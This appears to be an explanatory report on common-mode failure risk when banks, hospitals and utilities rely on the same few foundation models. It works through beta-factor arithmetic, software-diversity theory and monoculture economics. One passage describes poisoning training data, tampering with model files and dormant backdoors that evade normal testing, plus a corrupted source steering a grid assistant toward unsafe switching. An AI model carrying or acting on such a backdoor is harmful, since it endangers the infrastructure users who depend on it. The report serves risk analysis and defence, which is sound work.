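# Common-mode failure when many infrastructure operators rely on the same few foundation models

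## How separate operators come to share one point of failure

A foundation model is a large AI model that one developer trains once and that many organisations use or adapt for different tasks. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies now run parts of their work on such models, mostly without building or hosting them. When several organisations fail because of one fault in something they share, engineers call it a common-mode failure, or common-cause failure. In a textbook physical example, a second backup generator adds no protection against flooding because it is in the same basement as the first.

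Operators, the organisations that run essential services, can depend on the same foundation model even if they have no dealings with one another. A bank might use one vendor's software to sort money-laundering alerts, a hospital might use a second vendor's tool to pick out urgent referrals, and a power company might use a third vendor's product to plan repairs after storms. All three products could send their text to the same model, running in the same cloud. The companies that supply the model and the cloud are the providers, and their names might not appear on anything the operators bought.

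These three operators are invented, but the bank and the power company have close real counterparts. FIS, a large supplier of banking software, plans a range of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps) for financial crime, credit decisions, customer onboarding and fraud prevention, all running on Anthropic's model Claude. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first to deploy the financial-crime agent, according to RegTech Analyst's *FIS and Anthropic bring agentic AI to AML investigations*. Microsoft lists products from two suppliers to utilities, Itron and Schneider Electric, that both use Microsoft's AI. The operator of California's grid is also relying on a specialist vendor, OATI, to pilot generative AI for managing outages, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025).

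### Common mode and cascade

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one operator to another because the second depends on the first. Power and telecoms are the standard example. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) describes how grids need communication networks for monitoring and control, while those networks need electricity, so a failure in either can spread to the other. In a common-mode failure, operators fail because of something they share, even if none of them depends on another. A bank's software and a hospital's referral tool can both stop working because they rely on the same foundation model, although the bank does not need the referral tool.

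Remedies for a cascade may not work against a common-mode failure. Backup batteries in a phone mast slow a cascade because they make the phone company less dependent on the grid. They don't protect against a fault in a model that both companies use, and a map of who trades with whom will not reveal that shared model. The two kinds of failure can also look alike. If two operators go down in the same hour, one may have brought down the other, or both may have the same supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) asks for separate explanations of how a failure starts and how it spreads, since evidence for one step does not automatically carry over to the rest.

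*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 226 sources on AI security in critical infrastructure, classifies a compromised shared model as "cross-system propagation", alongside true cascades. But its own definition of the AI supply chain describes the same thing as a common-mode risk across "otherwise independent organizations", which seems more accurate.

A common-cause failure and a cascade can also combine. Suppose the shared model goes down during a storm. The power company plans its repairs more slowly, so the hospital spends longer on its generators while its own referral tool is down. The extra hours on generators are a cascade from the power company, and they strain a hospital that the model outage has already weakened.

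Thapa and colleagues give a worse example, in which an attacker corrupts a source that a grid company's AI assistant relies on, such as a document channel or a model update. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure, and a tired member of staff accepts it, which puts strain on neighbouring systems. Their example involves only one grid company. If the neighbouring companies use the same assistant, the staff who should contain the disturbance may also be acting on bad advice.

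### Where operators with different vendors meet

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers: computing chips, cloud infrastructure, training data, pre-trained foundation models and the applications that people use. The Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, so it had banks and insurers in mind, but nothing in the scheme is specific to finance. It is easiest to understand by following the trio down from the top.

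In the application layer, the bank, the hospital and the power company are separate, with three vendors and three contracts. Whether other operators are also separate depends on the product, since the FSB finds that concentration among applications varies a lot. The Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* describes a US market for banks' core software in which three vendors (FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry) have large shares. Two American banks may therefore share a vendor even in the application layer.

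One layer down, all three operators rely on the same model. The FSB sees a tendency towards concentration because training a large general-purpose model takes a huge investment in research, computing and data before any customer pays. A vendor of hospital software will usually rent a model from a developer that has already made that investment, so even vendors that compete with one another may rely on the same few models. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that a company's exposure may not change when it switches vendors, because both services run on the same model.

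Suppose the hospital's vendor switches to a rival developer's model. The two models may still have learned from much of the same training data. Shared data cannot cause an outage, but it may lead both models to make the same mistake. The FSB warned in 2024 that similar data and architecture can produce correlated outputs. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the supply chain.

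The rival models may also run in the same cloud. The FSB describes the cloud market as significantly concentrated among a few global companies, with high costs for customers who want to leave. An operator can avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned parameters so that others can run copies on their own machines. Neither a cloud outage nor a decision by the developer can then make the model unavailable. But if ten operators run local copies of the same file, all ten copies contain any defect in it.

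Chips are the most concentrated layer. Few operators buy them directly. Most depend on them indirectly through their cloud company, an arrangement the FSB calls an nth-party dependency (a supplier's supplier, however many steps away). A chip shortage makes capacity scarce and expensive over months but does not switch off models that are already running, so problems in this layer mostly take effect slowly, unless the chips themselves turn out to have a flaw.

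The FSB points to vertical integration, where one technology company sells the cloud, the model and perhaps the application too. An operator that lists its cloud and model contracts as two dependencies may have only one.

### Four ways to fail together

Analyses often divide the danger into two kinds. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* separates single points of failure, which arise from having few AI providers, from model uniformity, which gives many users correlated exposures. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports a similar split from a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, between concentration risk, where a common supplier may stop working, and correlation risk, where systems keep running but err in similar ways. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) adds that failures could spread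 across entire industries. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it shows what well-placed people worry about but does not measure how often such failures occur.

Two categories are too few here, because a version change and a deliberate compromise each follow their own timetable. Timing matters because harm that arrives everywhere in the same minute overwhelms people who could have handled the cases one at a time. If the harm builds up gradually instead, it may go unnoticed for months.

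**The service stops, or someone withdraws it.** In this simplest case, the interruption reaches every user at once. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a worldwide Microsoft outage in November 2026 that interrupted email, the Teams messaging service and the AI assistant Copilot together. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade.

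A service can also become unavailable without a technical fault. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models abruptly for all customers. Americans lost access too because the ban covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in late June, and general access to Fable returned around the start of July. Spare data centres would not have helped, but Anthropic's other models stayed up, so customers who could make do with one of those could switch.

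**A new version changes behaviour.** *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* describes how this could affect insurers. Many of them would use a model to turn a document or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the insurer's own pricing formula takes as input. A new version can produce different numbers for the same document, and a formula fitted to the old numbers may need refitting. If customers can stay on a fixed version, they will switch on different days, and the early ones can warn the rest. But a provider can also change settings, such as how much computation goes into reasoning, without changing the version name. Such a change can reach all customers at once, and they can be slow to notice it because the service stays up and the answers are only somewhat worse than the ones they tested.

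Even a correct model update can lead several operators to act at once. If a corrected model shows higher flood risk in a region, several insurers may raise their reserves or cut back cover there at the same time. Each is acting on better information, but householders still find several companies withdrawing cover together.

**The model gives the same wrong answer to similar inputs.** The harm normally builds up case by case, through repeated rather than simultaneous error. The same insurance paper gives the hypothetical example of a language model that reads claim files and mistakes a threat to sue for a lawsuit already filed. One insurer sets aside too much money on a Monday, another does so on the Thursday, and neither error triggers an alert. Operators share this risk when they give the model similar cases, so ten banks screening similar payments could easily have the same blind spot.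 The bank, the hospital and the power company have much less of this risk in common because they ask such different questions, even though they would all lose their tools in the same outage.

Repeated error can later cause simultaneous harm. If many insurers use one physical forecasting model and it misses a local flood hazard, all of their loss estimates may miss it too, one policy at a time, over years. When the flood comes, the claims arrive in the same week. However, the insurance paper notes that using one model does not prove that insurers will make identical decisions, because they hold different portfolios, adapt the model differently and feed its output into different formulas.

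**Someone compromises the model or its supply chain.** The attacker might poison the training data, tamper with published model files, or get into an update channel or a collection of documents that the model consults. Thapa and colleagues stress that the compromise can lie dormant. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass its normal tests if they don't include the trigger. The flaw therefore spreads unnoticed as operators install the model, and the attacker may be able to choose whether to cause harm all at once or leak data slowly.

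Attackers, unlike power cuts, choose their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a group of financial institutions whose agents all call one shared service, which becomes a more valuable target as more institutions depend on it. Past some threshold, a rational attacker concentrates on that service. The numbers in the model are illustrative, but the reasoning is persuasive, and it implies that sharing could make this kind of failure more likely as well as more widespread.

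There is still little direct evidence on how AI failures spread through real infrastructure. Of the sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 concern new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 concern propagation between systems.

### What a single assessment takes for granted

Before the hospital adopts its referral tool, it will plan for what to do if the tool fails. Nurses might read the referrals by hand and, if the queue gets too long, the hospital might send patients to another hospital across town. This plan is sensible if only this hospital's tool fails, but it assumes that the other hospital is working normally, and the other hospital may use the same model. Similarly, the bank's plan could assume that customers have a card from another bank, and the power company's plan could assume that a neighbouring utility can lend it planners.

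Each of these assessors examines one deployment and generally cannot see other operators' contracts, so overlooking a shared dependency is not carelessness. Operators often cannot list all the components beneath their own software, since the inventories meant for this (AI bills of materials) are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues. They also describe a "scope gap" in research, where test environments usually model a bounded system while real infrastructure has dependencies across sectors.

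The Financial Stability Board notes that supervisors in many countries also examine model risk one institution at a time. The few authorities that assess how critical an AI service is tend to rely on each institution's own judgement, which the FSB calls "highly firm specific". Fifty banks could each honestly judge a tool to be minor without anyone assessing what would happen if they all lost it at once. The FSB suggests that authorities pool data across institutions, which no single bank could do.

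The joint loss may be no worse than the fifty separate ones combined. If the losses add up, sharing a provider moves them onto the same day but leaves the average total unchanged. The total grows only if losing many operators together is worse than losing them at different times, or if sharing makes failure more likely, as it may with an attacker. Sharing can also reduce harm, because a provider that repairs a defect once repairs it for every customer who adopts the new version, and a large provider may be more reliable than anything a small hospital could run itself. The question is whether, after accounting for these effects, sharing a few foundation models causes more harm than the separate assessments would show in total.

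## How sharing changes the probability and size of joint failure

Nuclear engineers studied a version of this problem long before foundation models existed. A reactor may have four emergency pumps when one or two would be enough. If the pumps fail independently, meaning that the failure of one gives no information about the others, the chance of losing all four at once is tiny. A single maintenance mistake that disables all four can be far more likely than four independent failures.

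### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for such mistakes is the beta-factor model. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), it was the first model that analysts applied to common-cause failures in risk assessment. The model assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that stop every unit in the group and the rest from causes that stop one unit alone, so it excludes causes that would stop just two pumps out of four. If a unit's total probability of failure is Q, it fails alone with probability (1 − β)Q, and the whole group fails together with probability βQ.

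Suppose 20 operators each rely on an AI tool, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in any given week. On average, 0.2 operators fail per week, or one every five weeks. If the failures are independent (β = 0), the chance that ten or more operators fail in the same week is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so in practice it never happens.

Suppose instead that all 20 tools run on one foundation model and β is 0.1. Each operator's weekly risk is still about 1%, but 0.1 percentage points of it now come from faults in the shared model. The average number of failures stays at almost exactly 0.2 per week. The chance that ten or more operators fail together in a given week rises to about 10⁻³, because a shared fault stops all 20 about once every thousand weeks (roughly 19 years).

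No operator could detect this change from its own records, because each still loses its tool about one week in a hundred. A regulator who counted the weeks with at least one failure would see a slight improvement, from 18% of weeks to 17%, because some failures that used to fall in separate weeks now fall in the same week.

Adding operators does not reduce the risk from the shared model. With 2,000 operators instead of 20, the share that fails from separate causes stays close to 0.9% each week, but all 2,000 still stop in one week in a thousand. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of this for groups of AI agents on one foundation model. Their measure is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst periods. As the group grows, losses from separate causes average out, but the loss from the shared model does not shrink.

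### How far the model stretches to twenty operators

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, the beta-factor model is reasonably accurate only for groups of up to three or four units, where it slightly overstates the risk. It overstates the risk more in larger groups, because real shared causes often stop only some of the units. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events at American reactors from 1997 to 2020, of which only 69, about one in six, were complete failures.

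Operators that share a foundation model are likely to differ in how a shared fault affects them. Some will have a fallback, some will be using an older version, and some will not need the tool that day. Suppose the shared fault occurs twice as often but stops each operator with a probability of only one half. Each operator's own risk does not change. The chance of losing all 20 falls from one in a thousand to about two in a billion, but the chance of losing ten or more is still about one in a thousand. The example's main result therefore requires the shared fault to stop a large share of the operators, but not all of them. If the fault occurred five times as often as at first and stopped each operator with a probability of one fifth, ten or more would fail together only about once in 70,000 weeks.

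Engineers now mostly use models that allow for partial failure. One of them, the alpha-factor model, uses separate numbers for the shares of failure events that involve exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. These models describe large groups better, but engineers have to estimate more numbers from the same few events.

To produce a joint failure, a shared cause must also reach several units. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which adapts the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems, defines a common-cause failure as having both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide gives the example of three pumps that need the same monthly maintenance. If the crew services them a month apart and tests each one before servicing the next, it will probably discover a mistake on the first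 pump before repeating it on the third. Staggering the work this way lowers β even if the crew makes mistakes just as often. For the 20 operators, a defective update that reaches everyone overnight gives a higher β than the same update released over several weeks.

### When joint failure costs more than separate failures

β changes which failures coincide, without changing how many there are on average. So if harm simply adds up, the expected weekly total is the same with a shared model as without one. The weekly figures vary more, but an insurer or government that could spread costs over many years would have little reason to mind.

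Under convex consequence, harm grows faster than in proportion to the number of operators failing. A simple model makes harm proportional to the square of that number, so two failures together cause four times the harm of one, and 20 cause 400 times. Expected harm then rises from about 0.24 to about 0.61 when β goes from 0 to 0.1, where 1 is the harm from one operator failing alone. The increase comes from the one week in a thousand when all 20 operators fail, which contributes 0.4 (400 × 0.001).

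One of several reasons to expect harm of this shape in essential services is the loss of mutual aid, as when the hospital across town has also lost its referral tool. This kind of help depends on how often two operators fail together. For any two of the 20, the probability of this is 1 in 10,000 per week if they fail independently and about 11 in 10,000 if β is 0.1. The number of pairs among the failed operators grows roughly with the square of how many have failed, which is one reason to use a square for harm.

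When operators fail together, they may have to queue for repairs. If a single specialist team can restore one operator per day, ten failures in ten different weeks cause ten operator-days of disruption in total. If all ten happen on the same morning, the first operator waits one day and the last waits ten, for a total of 55 operator-days. This would apply if each operator's records needed separate correction after a model had been giving wrong answers, but not to a simple outage, where the provider repairs the service once for everyone.

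Safeguards may also work less well when operators need them most. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a bad state of the world increases the harm agents can do and reduces the capacity to contain it, because the people who review the agents' actions have too much to check.

The results are most extreme when there is spare capacity. Suppose the working hospitals in a region can absorb the patients of up to three failed hospitals with little harm, but every failure beyond the third leaves patients without care. The table compares this with the other forms of harm. In the second row, a team repairs one operator a day, and in the last row, harm is the number of failures beyond three.

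| How harm grows with the number failing | Expected weekly harm, β = 0 | Expected weekly harm, β = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| Queue for one repair team | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.9 times |
| With the square | 0.24 | 0.61 | 2.6 times |
| Only beyond three failures | 0.00004 | 0.017 | almost 400 times |

Every row has the same 20 operators with the same failure rates. An analyst who knew β exactly but not the region's spare capacity could still misjudge the harm from sharing by a factor of hundreds. The last row also starts from a very small number because separate failures almost never exhaust the spare capacity. Nearly all of the remaining harm therefore comes from the shared fault.

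In many cases, the total harm from a joint failure is just the sum of the harm to each operator. If 20 banks lose the tool that drafts their internal reports, staff at each bank write reports more slowly, but the delays at one bank don't make those at another worse. The same is true of a backlog of alerts that each bank can clear later with its own staff. A joint failure can even do less harm than separate ones, because a single investigation can find the fault for everyone and an authority can extend a filing deadline for the whole industry at once. Operators that do unrelated work may also lose little help by failing together, since a bank, for example, could not have taken a hospital's patients.

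### Separately built systems can still fail together

β may stay above 0 even if every operator uses a model from a different developer. Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. They would give several isolated teams the same specification, run all of the resulting programs and take a majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why programs written in complete isolation will generally still fail together.

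Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a program fails on a particular input, if someone picks the program at random from all those that competent teams might have written. On that one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Nobody knows in advance which input will come next, though, so the overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² across all inputs. If p is the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical program, that works out as:

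P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two hospitals use referral tools from unconnected developers. A tenth of all letters are handwritten, and each tool misreads a tenth of those but none of the typed ones, so each misreads 1% of all letters. If their errors were independent, both tools would misread the same letter 1 time in 10,000. But a letter has a 10% chance of being handwritten, and each tool then has a 10% chance of misreading it, so both misread the same letter 1 time in 1,000, which is ten times as often. If the first tool has misread a letter, the chance that the second will misread it too is 10% instead of 1%, because the first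 mistake is strong evidence that the letter was handwritten.

Separately written programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example they both fail on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as often, because the failures concentrate on a few hard inputs. Using two programs is therefore not much better than using one.

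Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. In their example, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs cause no failures, while the hardest cause a tenth of programs to fail. An engineer who assumed that programs fail independently would expect five to be enough to get the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but 17 would be needed. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

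Two copies of one model are an extreme case of the same formula. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, θ is either 0 or 1 for every input. When one copy fails on a letter, the other would too, so joint failure is as likely as the failure of a single copy.

The formula applies to two systems that receive the same input, so it suits two banks screening similar payments much better than a bank and a hospital. It also assumes that the developers work independently. Shared training data breaks that assumption, so rival models could fail together more often than differences in the difficulty of inputs alone would cause.

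### Building systems to be different

Eckhardt and Lee's teams were separate, but nothing made them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as other programming languages or other ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance of joint failure becomes:

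P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two systems can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the second hospital's tool reads handwriting perfectly but misreads a tenth of letters that contain tables, and a tenth of all letters contain tables. If no handwritten letter has a table, the two tools never misread the same letter. If a tenth of handwritten letters have tables, as chance would produce, both tools misread 1 letter in 10,000, the same rate as if their failures were independent. The rate is higher only if handwriting and tables tend to occur in the same letters.

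Littlewood and colleagues say that, with the knowledge available in 2001, no one could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report a negative covariance in one experiment, where researchers had planted the errors, but they call the case contrived. They think some benefit is realistic, because any two methods will differ a little in what they find hard. If the individual systems are equally reliable, this difference makes joint failure less likely than in Eckhardt and Lee's model, even when the covariance is positive.

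The condition about equal reliability matters when an operator chooses a second model. A model that is very different from the first but much worse can fail so often on the first model's hard cases that the pair does worse than two separately built systems of the better kind. Engineers therefore have to measure how far two systems fail together, because they cannot infer it from how the systems were built. The fact that two foundation models come from different companies is only weak evidence that they fail independently.

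### What a correlation does and does not show

Researchers usually report such measurements as a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. A common way to interpret ρ is to convert it into an effective number, which is how many fully independent systems would give the same averaging benefit as a group of N correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

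The formula comes from the variance of the average error across N systems. If the systems are independent, their errors partly cancel, and this variance is 1/N of a single system's. If every pair has correlation ρ, the errors cancel less, and the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as in the independent case. The effective number is the number of independent systems whose average error would have the same variance.

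*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to copies of one language model that trade with each other in a simulated market. At the measured correlation (ρ) of 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.43 here.

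In the 20-operator example, a β of 0.1 gives a correlation of about 0.1 between any two operators, so their effective number is about 7. This describes fairly well how much the share of failed operators varies from week to week, but treating the group as seven independent operators gives far too low an estimate of the chance of a large joint failure. Four or more of seven independent operators would fail together in about 3 of every 10 million weeks. The actual chance of losing at least half of the 20 in a given week is 1 in 1,000, roughly 3,000 times as high.

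The effective number is misleading here because ρ is an average over pairs of operators, and many different patterns of failure among 20 operators are consistent with the same pairwise behaviour. If 20 separately built referral tools all read the same letter, and each again misreads a tenth of handwritten letters, then each tool's failure rate is the same as in the other example and the correlation between tools is very nearly the same.

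| Twenty systems, each failing 1% of the time | Correlation between pairs | Expected square of the number failing | Chance that ten or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.24 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Separately built, with a tenth of inputs hard | 0.09 | 0.58 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Shared fault, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

A hard letter gives each of the 20 tools a 10% chance of failing, so about two typically fail. The shared fault is a hundred times rarer than a hard letter, but it makes all 20 fail. Any two tools have almost the same chance of failing together in either case, but the shared fault makes a failure of ten or more tools over a thousand times as likely.

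If harm grows with the square of the number of operators failing, its expected value depends only on the failure rate and the correlation ρ, so an analyst needs no other measure of dependence. But ρ is not nearly enough when serious harm starts only once half the operators are down. For a related reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, and they used the full distribution of difficulty instead.

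In the binomial failure rate model used in nuclear engineering, a shock reaches every unit in a group, and each unit then fails or survives independently. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, the first version of the model underestimated how often many units in a large group fail together. The later version adds a "lethal" shock that always makes every unit fail. Language models' errors can also cluster. Begin and colleagues found that their ten copies were all right or all wrong on a question much more often than if their errors were independent.

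### Nobody has measured β for shared foundation models

The value of 0.1 in the example is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. No one has measured β for operators that share a foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee, who give the most detailed mathematical treatment for finance, say that estimating such quantities from real deployments is the main open problem.

The nuclear industry's figures provide a measured value of β, though there is no reason to expect foundation models to match it. Ma and colleagues report that when one or both of a pair of motor-driven pumps fail to start, both fail in about 1% of cases. Each joint failure counts as two pump failures, so β is about 2%. With that value, the chance that ten or more of the 20 operators fail together would be 1 in 5,000 per week, and expected harm under the square rule would be 0.31. If β were 50%, the chance would be 1 in 200 and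 expected harm about 2.1. Even a β of 2% makes a joint failure of ten or more operators about a hundred billion times as likely as it would be if operators failed independently.

Estimation is difficult even with long records. Common-cause events at American reactors fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the lack of data to make future estimates harder. Values also vary widely between types of equipment. The published figures describe equipment within one reactor unit, and analysts worry that they would overstate the risk of the same fault striking two units, whose equipment probably has less in common. Apart from the model itself, banks and hospitals that share a model are likely to have less in common than two pumps in the same building.

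Shared failures are rare, so a short record is misleading. If the 20 operators kept records for ten years with a true β of 0.1, they would log more than 90 separate failures, but there would be a 59% chance that the shared fault had not occurred. Their data would then give a best estimate of 0 for β. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the same arithmetic, the operators would need 4,600 weeks, or 88 years, without a shared failure to be equally confident that the shared fault occurs no more than once in 1,000 weeks. Foundation models are replaced long before that, and the replacement may have different faults.

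Analysts do not need β for some failures. Ma and colleagues point out that if several pieces of equipment share one digital control system, analysts should represent this known dependence directly in their model of the plant. They can treat a provider's outage the same way, estimating its probability from the provider's outage record and its reach from a list of the operators that use the service, if someone has compiled one. β is for shared causes that nobody can list beforehand, such as a defect that no test has found or a backdoor that has not yet been triggered. These failures also have the fewest past cases from which to estimate β.

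## Why operators choose the same provider, and when that is worth the risk

An operator choosing a foundation model can compare prices, accuracy and past outages. It has little reason to ask what fraction of its failures it would share with other operators, because that fraction (β) does not affect how often its own tool fails. Many operators can therefore choose the same provider, each for good reasons, without anyone considering the risk that they will fail together. Economists have studied a related problem in hiring.

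### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. ("Monoculture" here means that many decision-makers use the same model, or models that behave alike.) Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives every buyer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

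Suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings, divides a list's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Suppose that factor is 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.2 for the vendor. The best candidate then comes first on a firm's own list 57% of the time and on the vendor's list 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

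| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm buys the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm buys the shared ranking | 0.641 | 0.619 |

Each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it, and each ends up with 0.619, slightly less than the 0.621 it would have had without the vendor. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

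When both firms use the better list, the average value of the hire rises from 0.714 to 0.739 for the firm that hires first, but falls slightly more, from 0.527 to 0.500, for the firm that hires second. The second firm loses because it has to take the second name on the shared list. If it used its own list and the two lists disagreed about who is best, it could hire its own first choice, who would be better on average than a runner-up.

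The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking must be worth more on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm will prefer but that leaves the two worse off than their own evaluators would.

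The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival already buys the ranking is indifferent about buying it too. The firm gains nothing from buying, but its rival is stronger than when neither firm bought, so the firm is worse off than before the ranking existed.

### How large the loss can be

The loss in the example is about 0.2%, and it occurs only when the shared list puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one of the firms would do better to keep its own evaluator, and above it, both firms gain from sharing. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. With three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 with sharing and 0.552 without it, and in a case with normally distributed errors the loss is about 4%. Under another common ranking formula, Plackett–Luce, sharing does no harm, and with some kinds of error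 a firm does better to use the same list as its rival even when its own evaluator is just as accurate.

They left open how bad the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when every firm makes its best individual choice, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources of advice.

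The argument compares the candidates hired under the best arrangement with those hired when firms choose for themselves. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from candidates whom earlier firms have already hired, the actual hires include those candidates and so provide at least half the value. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could then have switched to the method it uses in the best arrangement and done about as well. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least half.

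The bound requires that no hire has negative value and that rankings are more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if hires can have negative value, sharing can turn a combined gain into a combined loss.

Independent judgement can become much more valuable as the number of firms grows. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many employers and applicants. If each employer scores applicants independently, an applicant needs a high enough score from only one of them, so each applicant's highest score decides whether they get a job. As the number of employers grows, that highest score separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly, even if each individual score is poor. If all employers share one score, adding employers does not reduce its errors. The result for independent scores requires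 very large errors to be rare, and it weakens if some applicants apply to many more employers than others.

### What carries over to infrastructure

In these models, sharing does harm because a candidate whom one firm hires is no longer available to the next. Lenders compete in the same way for reliable borrowers, and neighbouring power companies may compete for repair crews after a storm. But hospitals don't compete with each other when they sort their referrals. If a shared model reads referral letters more accurately than each hospital's own software, the average quality of decisions goes up.

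Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also leaves out outages and attacks, because they wanted to show that sharing can do harm without them. Their result therefore adds nothing to the estimates of joint failure, but the incentive they describe applies more widely. Each operator can have a good reason to adopt a tool that leaves the group worse off, so a provider's popularity is poor evidence that so many operators should be using it.

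### The harm an operator leaves out

With outages, the incentive problem is an externality, meaning that some of the harm from an operator's choice falls on others. Suppose again that harm grows with the square of the number of operators failing. If a twentieth operator adopts a model that 19 already use, a failure of that model causes 400 units of harm instead of 361. The newcomer bears 1 of the 39 added units, and the other 38 fall on patients, customers and the other operators.

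Better information would not solve this, because a hospital that knew exactly who else used its model would still have to pay for a separate system that mostly benefited patients in other towns. It might gain something from using a different model, as a bank might win customers by staying open while its rivals are down. But failing along with everyone else can also be more comfortable than failing alone, because customers and regulators are more likely to blame the provider.

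Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for cyber attacks that spread between financial institutions. Each institution chooses how much to invest in prevention, such as taking away an AI agent's authority to make large payments. It invests too little because it ignores the harm it passes on to others. If there are two institutions and each one's risk includes half of the other's, each chooses only two-thirds of the prevention that would be best for the pair. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring the best level of prevention from every firm cut expected harm by 39%. Voluntary coordination would not achieve this in their model, because each firm's choice is already the best for itself whatever the others do.

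However, this theorem is about cascades, and the shortfall in prevention disappears if the institutions have no links through which an attack could spread. If operators share a provider but have no dealings with one another, the externality depends on convex harm instead.

### What the theorems show about a shared provider

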